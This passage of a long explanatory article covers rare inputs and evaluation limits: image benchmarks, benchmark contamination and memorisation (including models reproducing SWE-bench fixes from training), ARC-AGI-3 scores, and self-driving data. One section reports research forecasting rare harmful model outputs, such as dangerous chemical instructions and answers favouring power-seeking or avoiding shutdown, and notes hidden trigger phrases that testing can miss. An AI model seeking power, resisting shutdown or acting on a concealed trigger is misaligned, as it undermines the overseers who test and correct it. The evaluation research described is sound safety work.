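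The network made 60% more mistakes on the rebuilt test than on the original. Small differences in how the pictures were selected may explain much of this. If the original workers accepted a picture only when nearly everyone agreed, and the new workers were slightly less strict, the new test would contain more pictures that are hard to recognise.

The network was wrong on more than two thirds of ObjectNet's photographs. ObjectNet uses a different set of categories, so the 50-point drop isn't an exact comparison, but it is too large to be mainly due to the categories. Listing more photographs is a poor remedy because there are too many combinations to cover. If a single chair can appear in 50 positions, from 20 angles and in front of 1,000 backgrounds, that makes a million combinations. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training pictures per category, and nearly all of its chairs stand upright.

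The clicks help because they show which part of the picture the label refers to. Without them, a network can label many ordinary pictures correctly by recognising the kitchen instead of the kettle. The workers had to click anyway, so this information cost nothing extra, and it helped most on the tests whose pictures differed most from the training pictures.

These scores come from training on 1.28 million pictures. Networks trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures or more do much better on ObjectNet. But Li and Deng quote a 2017 finding that performance on vision tasks rises "linearly with orders of magnitude of training data size", so each equal gain takes ten times as much data as the one before. If accuracy on some object rises by 3 points per tenfold increase, going from 60% to 75% takes 100,000 times as many pictures. Random collection makes this worse for rare objects, because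 getting ten times as many pictures of a vaquita means collecting ten times as many pictures of everything.

### The experiment with 100 billion pairs

Wang and colleagues tested how much a tenfold increase in data still helps at the largest scale anyone had reported. They trained networks on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion pairs of pictures and texts from the web. Every network processed 100 billion pairs, so training repeated the smallest set about 100 times and went through the largest once. Any difference in results therefore comes from the variety of the data, not longer training.

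The table gives error rates for the largest network, which had about 600 million parameters. In the naming tests, the network matched pictures to category names without any training on the test's own examples. In the location tests, it had ten examples for each country or region.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: name the object | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
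| COCO: find the caption for a picture | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Bird species, from ten examples each | 41.6% | 39.1% | 36.3% |
| Dollar Street: name the household object | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| GeoDE: name the object | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Dollar Street: location | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| GeoDE: country | 56.9% | 50.2% | 47.6% |

Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs significantly improved results on tests of cultural diversity, such as Dollar Street and GeoDE, which contain photographs of everyday objects from many parts of the world. It made no significant difference on the standard tests taken together, which include ImageNet and COCO.

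Wang and colleagues' figures support a narrower claim than their conclusion that 100 billion pairs are vital for systems that work well for people everywhere. The large gains are in recognising where a picture was taken. In naming objects from around the world, the network improved by 1.2 points on Dollar Street and 0.1 on GeoDE, about as little as on ImageNet. The error in identifying bird species fell by 2.8 points, although that is a standard test. The extra data may therefore help mainly with fine distinctions that depend on rare details, whether or not those distinctions are cultural.

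Languages show the long tail more directly. English accounts for 35% of the collection, Telugu for 0.036% and Maori for 0.001%. A random sample of 1 billion pairs has only about 10,000 in Maori, and the full 100 billion have about a million. Rare languages gained more from the largest collection than common ones did. Wang and colleagues also tried raising each of seven rare languages to 1% of the training data by repeating its examples, so the network saw each Maori pair about a thousand times. Results improved considerably for the rare languages and became only slightly worse for the common ones. Repeating the rare examples is much cheaper than collecting ten times as much of everything, but it adds no new information.

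More data from the same source doesn't remove the source's biases. Given only the labels "male" and "female", the largest network matched 85.0% of random ImageNet pictures with "male" after training on 10 billion pairs and 86.6% after training on 100 billion.

### Copies, near-copies and pictures in between

Popular pictures appear on many websites, so a collection of 100 billion can easily include the test pictures themselves. Before training, Wang and colleagues removed duplicates of the pictures in more than 90 common tests. A lookup table that answers only on an exact match would have had no entry for any test picture. The largest network still named about 75% of the ImageNet pictures correctly, so copying can't explain its score. Other photographs of the same landmark or model of car were not removed as duplicates, and they may still make a test easier than it looks.

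Researchers also disagree about whether a network that recognises a new picture is interpolating (filling in between known examples) or extrapolating beyond them. By a strict definition, a new picture lies between stored ones only if it is a weighted average of them, with positive weights that add up to 1.

A new picture whose pixels are all either 0 (black) or 1 (white) never meets this definition. An average of 0s and 1s is 0 only if every value is 0, and 1 only if every value is 1, so any stored pictures that average to the new picture must be identical to it. Even someone who had stored all 2^784 possible pictures of 28 by 28 pixels except one could not produce the missing picture by averaging the others.

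Photographs have intermediate shades, so a weighted average of stored photographs can in principle match a new one. But the same weights must give the right value for all 3,072 numbers in even a tiny colour picture, which is very unlikely. Some researchers conclude that image networks practically always extrapolate. Others object that raw pixels are the wrong thing to compare, because a network first turns each picture into a list of more abstract features, and the features of a new cat picture may well lie between those of stored ones.

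The objection seems right about what matters in practice. Shifting a photograph of a striped shirt sideways by the width of one stripe changes nearly every pixel but not the label. Torralba and colleagues found better matches among the same stored pictures when they let pixels shift before the comparison, so whether a list has an entry near a new picture depends on how the program measures distance. In ACAS Xu, engineers chose the variables that describe an encounter, but an image network has to learn from its examples which differences between pictures matter.

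## Text from the web: what language models have already seen

Even a very large training set contains only a tiny fraction of all possible short texts, though text looks easier to list than photographs. A language model reads and writes tokens, each a short word or part of one. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^20, or 10^100, sequences of 20 tokens, which is roughly the length of a 15-word question. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) mention a model that learned from 15 trillion tokens. A text of that size contains at most 15 trillion different 20-token sequences, or about one in 10^87 of those possible.

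Nearly all of the 10^100 sequences are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would be 10^20 sensible sequences, almost seven million times as many as the training text can hold. There are only 10 billion pairs of tokens, however, so the text has room for each pair 1,500 times. A model has therefore been trained on nearly every common phrase but only a tiny fraction of the paragraphs that someone could write.

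We can learn little from these counts about the questions people actually ask, because many people ask the same ones. The answer to "What is the capital of France?", for example, appears many times in web text. To find out how much of a model's success on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) could come from having seen the questions during training, researchers have to search the training text for them.

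### Finding a sentence in 46 terabytes

Reading the whole text for every search would take too long, so search tools sort its endings alphabetically in advance. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. Each occurrence of "an" begins one of these endings, and those endings are next to each other in the list, so a program can find them quickly, as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a tool that searches a trillion tokens with such a list, called a suffix array, but the index takes up about six times as much space as the text.

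In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the index to 44% the size of the text. Their program keeps only every 32nd entry of the sorted list, but it stores the letter that comes before every ending. These letters compress well because the same letters tend to come before the same text. To count how often a word occurs, the program works from its last letter to its first. For "nan" in "banana", it starts with the two endings that begin with n. An a comes before both, so "an" occurs twice. An n comes before one of those and a b before the other, so "nan" occurs once. One computer indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days, and a search for a short phrase takes less than half a second.

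### Test questions in the training text

Xu and colleagues check whether a collection of text contains a test question by cutting the question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and searching the collection for every string. If it contains at least 80% of the strings, they call the question "dirty". The table gives the percentage of test questions that are dirty in two training collections, the Pile and DCLM-baseline, and in two web crawls from early 2025.

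| Benchmark | Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | First 2025 crawl | Second 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
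| MBPP (short Python exercises) | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench (bug fixes in real software) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

SQuAD's 40.1% matters less than it seems to, because for reading comprehension Xu and colleagues searched for the passage instead of the question, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which is widely copied across the web. MMLU's 27.7% is more serious. Of all the dirty entries in DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the same form as in the test, and only 10.9% appeared without an answer.

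The 30 AIME problems date from 2024, so the two older collections couldn't contain them, but the first crawl of 2025 contained three. Once people discuss a new benchmark online, its problems soon start to appear in web crawls.

Exact matching is easy to defeat. Suppose a question yields 30 strings and a collection contains them all. If someone changes one word in the middle of the collection's copy, about eight strings no longer match, and the share that match drops to 73%. The question no longer counts as dirty, although anyone who had seen the altered copy would know the answer.

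### The same task in other words

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for test items that the training data contain in a different form. They used Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. A separate network turned each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. For each test item, the researchers took the 100 closest matches in each of five training datasets and had another language model judge whether learning to solve the match would be enough to solve the test item. They call a match that passes this check a semantic duplicate.

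All of the MBPP exercises had at least one semantic duplicate, compared with at most 1.4% in Xu and colleagues' search for exact matches. Semantic duplicates also turned up for 76% of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Developers try to remove test questions from training data, but the best published filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

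The CodeForces figure is less certain than the MBPP one. When checked against human labels, the judging model had wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs as duplicates. Even a 1% error rate would give 63% of problems at least one false duplicate among 100 matches. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors. A safer figure is the 28% of CodeForces problems whose single closest match was a duplicate. For MBPP, about 40% of the close matches were duplicates, far more than the judging model's errors could explain.

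MBPP's exercises are also ordinary. One is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have done. The training data contain that task because people often need it, just as chess databases contain the popular openings. The web may contain nearly all everyday programming tasks of this size.

### What a model gains from duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86%, and it rose just as much on the other half, which the model hadn't trained on. On a related benchmark of detective stories, the score stayed at about 28%. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, because the model improves on new items of the same kind but not on similar tasks from elsewhere.

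The detective stories are a poor comparison, since guessing scores 24% and Olmo 3 may be too weak to solve them. In the same experiment with MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the score on another set of programming exercises from 55% to 67%. The generalisation seems to be shallower on some tasks than on others.

In a further experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues included four duplicates of each practised item in 10,000 training examples, which they consider a natural amount. Three models trained on this data scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unpractised MuSR items than models trained on clean data. But the researchers based that amount on MBPP, where duplicates are unusually common, and they found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo 3 data they searched. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much duplication has raised published MuSR scores.

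People sometimes test for memorisation by rewording a question and checking whether the model still gets it right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording can turn wrong answers right as well as right answers wrong, so a lower score on reworded questions may partly reflect sensitivity to wording rather than memorisation.

### How much a model can store

A model can repeat only what it can store. To measure this capacity, Morris and colleagues trained small networks on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it took 64 × 11 = 704 bits to write down. A trained network can predict the sequences it remembers, so they can be written in fewer bits with its help. The number of bits saved is the amount the network has stored.

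As the researchers added sequences, the amount each network stored rose and then levelled off. One network with 6.9 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. Across all sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the limit only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

Estimates from other set-ups differ. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for networks trained on random labels, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) gives 2 to 4 bits per parameter for factual knowledge.

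At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 29 billion bits. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, it has one bit of storage for every 520 tokens. Even if each token could be compressed to one bit, the model could hold only 0.2% of its training text.

The argument is weaker for very large models. The largest model of known size that Bojie Li tested has 1.6 trillion parameters. At the same rate, it could store 5.8 trillion bits, or more than a third of a bit per token of the same text. That is still far too little for a full copy, because real text takes more than one bit per token and the model also needs its parameters for other things. But it could hold a great many test questions with their answers. The rate comes from networks with at most 20 million parameters, so it may not hold for a model 80,000 times that size.

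Unlike a lookup table, a language model may also fail to store facts that appear many times in its training text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. When the biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a network with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Above 30%, it began to learn them. Gu and colleagues explain that a network with limited capacity uses it where it reduces the total error most, and below a certain share, that means using it for the web text instead of the biographies.

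Bojie Li's results help separate stored facts from learned methods. He asked models 1,400 factual questions, from well known to very obscure. Some facts, such as a museum's founding year, can't be worked out from anything else, so a model has to store them. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but newer models of the same size did no better than older ones. On reasoning tests, however, small models have caught up with much larger predecessors within a few years. Apparently, methods for solving problems can be made more compact in a way that lists of unrelated facts can't. Li's selection of questions somewhat exaggerates the link between model size and accuracy, because he dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right.

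### When the output matches the training text

Text that a model writes may match its training data word for word without being a stored copy. Morris and colleagues gave networks the first 32 tokens of 64-token passages and checked whether the networks produced the rest exactly. Networks with a very small training set did so for every training passage. As the training set grew, the success rate on training passages fell until it was nearly the same as on passages outside the training set. The continuations that the networks still got right were predictable, like the end of a well-known phrase.

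The researchers had carefully removed duplicates from the training text. On the ordinary web, a popular poem or software licence appears thousands of times, so a model is much more likely to store it. A match is stronger evidence of memorisation if the passage is long and hard to guess.

### A contaminated benchmark: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the program's code from before the repair, and has to fix the bug. It succeeds if its code passes hidden tests. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gives two reasons: faulty tests and tasks that models had seen in training.

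Xu and colleagues found exact matches for only one of the 500 tasks in each of their 2025 crawls. But most of the text they searched comes from web pages, and model developers also train on the software projects themselves, where the repairs are public.

#### Faulty tests

OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

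- In 49 tasks, the tests demand a particular way of solving the problem. One requires a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions, so a correct repair with any other name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests check for things the report doesn't ask for. One task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.
- The other seven tasks have various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, although some of the 362 that OpenAI didn't review may be faulty too. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best score of 80.9% was already close to that, so faulty tests may explain most of the remaining failures.

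#### Tasks seen in training

Scores are too low when the tests are faulty and too high when the model has trained on the tasks. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its engineers thought were almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter named "edit_only" that the task doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software added a parameter with that name.

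OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the official solution and 15 turns to draw out information about the task from the other model. All three models could reproduce the official repair or exact details of the report for some tasks. When the prompt contained only a task's identification number, Gemini's output described the bug and the exact change that fixed it.

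The published examples differ in strength. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and a good programmer could guess most of the repair from that. But Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, which would be very hard to guess. A second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answers.

OpenAI says that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen, but it doesn't report how much more likely, how many of the 500 tasks they had seen, or how many points this added to their scores. Its conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark is plausible, but the audit provides much stronger evidence for the figures on faulty tests. Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

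OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because none of the models it tested could reproduce a complete fix from the benchmark from memory. After a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken too. New tasks can prevent memorisation, but they still need correct labels.

### Chollet's argument and the ARC tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that developers can make a system skilled at any fixed task by adding examples until nearly every input in use resembles one of them. That skill may vanish when the task changes. A complete lookup table is the extreme case, with perfect skill and no generalisation. Chollet therefore proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account its earlier experience and built-in knowledge.

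François Chollet's ARC tests are designed to make stored answers useless. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, which is different for every puzzle, and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the third version replaces these puzzles with interactive games to test exploration, planning and memory as well.

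The games in ARC-AGI-3 are played on 64-by-64 grids and come without instructions, so players have to find out what their actions do and what the goal is. Players need no language, only basic notions such as objects. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games and two sets of 55 that the organisers don't release, so developers can't simply collect solutions to the unreleased games.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who play the game for the first time. Later levels count for more, so the levels in a five-level game have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15. A model that completes the first three levels as efficiently as people do scores 6/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions, each of those levels counts for (1/2)², or a quarter, as much, and the score drops to 10%. A low score can therefore mean that a model completed no levels or that it completed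 some inefficiently.

### From below 1% to 62.7% in six months

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, while frontier models scored below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the 55 games the organisers use for their own evaluations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own.

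Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the game and lets it keep notes. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. When both models use the standard harness, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

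The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that many of its failures on the standard harness came from failing to retain what it had already worked out. Even with reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% on the other harness. Perhaps its training had already taught it how such games tend to work, although it could still learn from its earlier moves.

Astra's result is strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what they have stored. Unless the unreleased games leaked, Astra had no list of their solutions. But Chollet's argument is also about how a system acquires its skill, and the score is based on the number of actions a model takes during a game, not on how much it practised in training. The 25 public games show developers what the hidden ones are like, and a program could generate thousands of similar games for practice. If OpenAI trained Astra on such games,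 the score would partly reflect how well skill carries over between games of the same family. Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR experiment had a similar result on a smaller scale.

The skill would still have some value after practice of this kind. A system that learns from generated games how to work out the rules of a new one has learned something general, much as the 200 cases of column addition cover numbers of any length. Spiesberger and colleagues concede that developers may not need broader generalisation if they can bring every common task into the training data. Language models' illegal moves in unfamiliar chess positions suggest that this works less well for uncommon tasks. To find out how far Astra's skill extends, testers would need games of a type that its developers couldn't have anticipated, or a record of how its score changed with the amount of practice.

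### Estimating what a model rarely does

Nobody can check a model's answers by trying every prompt. At a billion prompts a second, testing all 10^100 possible sequences of 20 tokens would take more than 10^83 years, and most real prompts are longer. Developers therefore test a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, while a popular model may answer billions a day. If 1,000 random test prompts produce no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful answers per million prompts.

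*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from each test prompt. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a prompt that the model refuses once may produce dangerous instructions in one of 10,000 attempts. The researchers measure this probability for each prompt, then use the ten highest values to predict the highest value among many more prompts.

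Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10^-6 of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10^-4. With ten times as many prompts, the exponent shrinks by a third, from -6 to -4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase shrinks it by the same proportion. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10^-2.7, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^-1.8, or 1.7%. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect this pattern, which holds for the upper ends of many common distributions.

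Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When it used 900 prompts to predict results for 90,000, 86% of its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over all the combinations of sizes and models they tried. The remaining predictions could be far off, and the average error for the worst prompt was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores did worse. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method, which matters because developers would usually rather overestimate the risk than underestimate it.

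Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 prompts, the researchers instead generated at least 100 answers to each prompt and looked for a keyword. These predictions were much closer, typically within a factor of 1.5. The predictions also worked fairly well when the behaviour was choosing multiple-choice answers that involve gaining power or avoiding being switched off, by a model given ordinary instructions such as to assist with sales or medical questions.

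Small risks can add up over many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

The predictions depend on the test prompts coming from the same source as the prompts in real use. Users who want harmful answers may change their approach when one fails, and new users may bring requests that nobody made during testing. Jones and colleagues leave such changes for later work. They checked predictions only up to a few hundred thousand prompts, because generating billions would cost too much. They expect the method to extend to billions, but a pattern that holds over a hundredfold or thousandfold increase may not hold over a millionfold one.

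The method can also miss behaviour that has a separate trigger. Suppose a model gives harmful answers only to prompts that contain a certain rare phrase, and the phrase doesn't occur in the test set. The ten riskiest test prompts then provide no evidence of this behaviour, just as a sample without the all-zeros string provides no evidence of that string's correct answer in György and colleagues' first example.

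## Driving: billions of recorded miles and rare events

Self-driving cars, like chatbots, receive far more inputs than anyone can test, and a wrong action can kill someone within seconds. Each input is the latest stretch of readings from the car's cameras and other sensors, and its label is a safe action, such as braking or changing lanes. Nobody can list all these inputs, but some companies hope to record so much driving that a car will rarely encounter a situation missing from its training data.

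Recorded driving is an imperfect source of labels. A driver approaching a slow lorry may have several safe choices, but the recording contains only the one the driver took. Recordings may also contain mistakes, such as rolling through a stop sign.

### Ten billion miles

In January 2026 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, wrote on X that roughly "10 billion miles of training data is needed to achieve safe unsupervised self ..." because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". According to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk*, he was replying to Paul Beisel, formerly of Apple and Rivian, who had argued that rivals couldn't catch up with Tesla through simulation and limited road testing. Musk had earlier spoken of 6 billion miles, but that was his estimate of what regulators worldwide would require, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026)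 cites the difference to accuse him of moving the goalposts.

People usually compare this target with miles driven on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a system Tesla sells to its customers. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026) gives yearly totals that rise from about 6 million miles in 2021 to 4.25 billion in 2025. The total on Tesla's safety page reached 8.4 billion by the start of March 2026 and passed 10 billion in early May. Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*, an Indian news report, gives a total of 18 billion by late November, about 40% of it in cities.

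Tesla passed the mark without releasing unsupervised driving for customers' cars. It had missed its target of the end of 2025, and Musk then said late 2026 at the earliest. On Tesla's third-quarter results call, Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, moved the date to the second quarter of 2027. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) adds that owners will be able to use it only by lending their cars to Tesla's Robotaxi service, inside that service's zones.

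This doesn't refute Musk, who said that the miles were needed, not that they would be enough. It is unclear which miles he meant. Teslarati's *Tesla announces crazy new Full Self-Driving milestone* (2026) distinguishes training data from miles driven on FSD. People driving Teslas by hand cover over 30 billion miles a year in the United States alone, by Tesla's figures. If those miles count, the fleet covers 10 billion about every four months and passed the mark long ago. The total on the safety page adds up the distances that cars report when they park, including those driven on software that Tesla has since replaced, so it isn't a count of training examples either.

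### Rare conditions combine

A mile of empty motorway on a dry afternoon adds almost nothing to a training set that already has millions like it. The useful miles are the unusual ones, and the most unusual combine several fairly rare conditions.

Suppose each of 30 unusual conditions occurs on one mile in 1,000, independently of the others. These conditions might include a flooded lane, a broken traffic light, a person directing traffic by hand or a mattress on the road. The frequency of a combination is then the product of the separate frequencies, so two given conditions occur together on one mile in a million.

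| Conditions at once | Possible combinations | Frequency of each | Average sightings of each in 10 billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 435 | one in a million miles | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4,060 | one in a billion miles | 10 |
| 4 | 27,405 | one in a trillion miles | 0.01 |

Ten billion miles would almost certainly include every pair and very probably every group of three, but only about 1% of the groups of four. Yet some group of four turns up about once in 36 million miles. Tesla's customers drove roughly 45 million miles a day on FSD in November 2026, so they would meet a group of four more than once a day, and about 99% of the time it would be a combination absent from the first 10 billion miles. This missing mass is a tiny share of all miles driven, but it may contain a large share of the dangerous miles.

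Recording ten times as many miles would raise the share of groups of four on record only from 1% to about 10%, and almost all groups of five would still be missing.

The example treats conditions as independent, so it underestimates how often some combinations appear in the recordings. Heavy rain floods lanes, hides road markings and causes crashes, so these occur together far more often than the product of their probabilities suggests. But the example also underestimates how many different situations there are, because 30 conditions is a very short list and a flooded lane can look different every time.

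Not every combination needs its own entry, either. A car that slows down for anything it can't identify will handle thousands of combinations correctly without having encountered them. Electrek makes a similar point about good human drivers, who can deal safely with a wide range of new situations. The number of miles on record doesn't measure this ability to generalise.

### Why a few sightings may not be enough

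A network may not learn a rare situation even when it appears in the recordings. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, who lead the driver-assistance company Mobileye, explain why with a simplified model in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026). In the model, nine out of ten training examples are of one common type that has two equally correct labels, and each example carries one of the two, chosen at random. The rest are rare cases with only one correct label each.

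After T examples, the network has met a rare case of probability p about pT times, and each time the training moves its parameters in the right direction. The common examples meanwhile move the parameters at random. Random movements partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of T. They also spread over all d dimensions of the input, which leaves about √(T/d) in the direction that matters for the rare case. The network learns the rare case once pT exceeds √(T/d), which requires

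T ≥ 1/(d × p²)

A case that is ten times rarer therefore needs 100 times as much data. With d = 100, a case with a probability of 1 in 1,000 needs on the order of 10,000 examples and appears in about ten of them. A case with a probability of 1 in 10,000 needs a million examples and has to appear in about 100 of them.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua relate this to scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as its training data grow. Citing the "Chinchilla" law for language models, they assume the error is proportional to T^(−0.1), where T is the amount of data. Reducing the error a hundredfold would take 10^20 times as much data. This seems too pessimistic a reading of Chinchilla. The original 2022 study fitted an exponent of about 0.28 for data, and only to the part of the error that more data can remove. With 0.28, a hundredfold reduction takes about 14 million times as much data,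 which is still impossible for a company that already has billions of miles. Errors in predicting text may also be a poor guide to errors in driving.

The simplified model assumes that training treats all examples equally. If engineers raise the share of the rarer case from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the number of examples the formula requires falls from a million to about 100. So the argument is against adding more unselected miles, and Mobileye has a commercial interest in that argument because it has built tools for selecting miles.

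### Searching for failures and generating more of them

One of these tools, Meteor, looks for kinds of situation in which a driving model fails repeatedly. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes its work on a model that overlooked some pedestrians:

1. Meteor examines individual failures and proposes a cause. In this case, the model seemed to need a visible head, torso and legs to recognise a person.
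2. It writes search queries for similar scenes, such as "Torso visible, no legs" and "Feet hidden by car hood".
3. It runs the queries on a database of millions of hours of driving, in which another model has already described every clip in words.
4. It tests the driving model on the results. If the error is much higher there than on average, the proposed cause is probably right.
5. It adds the scenes it found to the training data.

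Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a second tool, Genario, which makes artificial video of the same kind of scene with different lighting, weather and road layouts.

Like György and colleagues, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that a low average error can hide a rare situation in which the model always fails. They train the model to reduce the average error within the worst kind of situation, rather than requiring a correct answer on every input. Averaging within a kind matters because some failures come from wrong labels or a single odd frame, and training on the worst individual examples would focus on those.

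Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the long tail "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools", but this is true only of the names for situations. "Motorcycle rider lying in the road" is one entry that covers an unlimited number of scenes, and the car still has to generalise from the examples to the rest. Mobileye also deliberately leaves out what it calls black swans, combinations so unusual that they won't recur. The search starts from recorded failures, so it is less likely to find a situation that no car in the database has encountered. None of Mobileye's posts on these tools gives error rates from before and after their use, so their benefit remains a company claim.

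Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, also simulates situations its cars have never encountered. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind program trained on a very large collection of videos to produce scenes a user can move through. The simulator produces matching camera images and lidar readings (lidar measures distances with laser light). Its published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a lion.

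Replaying a recording isn't enough for such tests, because the recorded traffic doesn't react to what the car does. If the program brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind may drive straight through the simulated one. In a closed-loop simulation, other road users respond, but this makes the test more realistic only if they respond as real people would, which the simulator also has to learn from recordings. Engineers, or a program they use, must also come up with the rare events to simulate, such as an elephant on the road.

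### Waymo's case against relying on data alone

By August 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company argues that safe driving takes several things besides data:

- Lidar and radar supplement the cameras. Radar, for example, works in fog and heavy rain.
- Detailed maps tell the car in advance where the lanes and signs are, so that its computer can concentrate on what is new.
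- A separate program checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it.
- A slower model trained on pictures and text gives hints about unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic at a crash.

The third point is aimed at "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns sensor readings directly into steering and braking. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing them. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that Waymo had tried such systems and found that they didn't meet its safety standard at the scale it operates at. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards Waymo recommends would also favour Waymo, which has a head start of many years, and that Waymo's experience doesn't settle the debate.

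Tesla itself is supplementing its fleet's driving data with other sources. Tesla says in its release notes for FSD version 15, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), that it trained the image-processing part of the network on millions of internet videos "for improved generalization". It claims that this made critical interventions 25 times rarer, but doesn't explain in the notes how it measured them. The three companies disagree about sensors and maps, but all now use models trained on data other than their own driving recordings.

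### How many miles a safety claim takes

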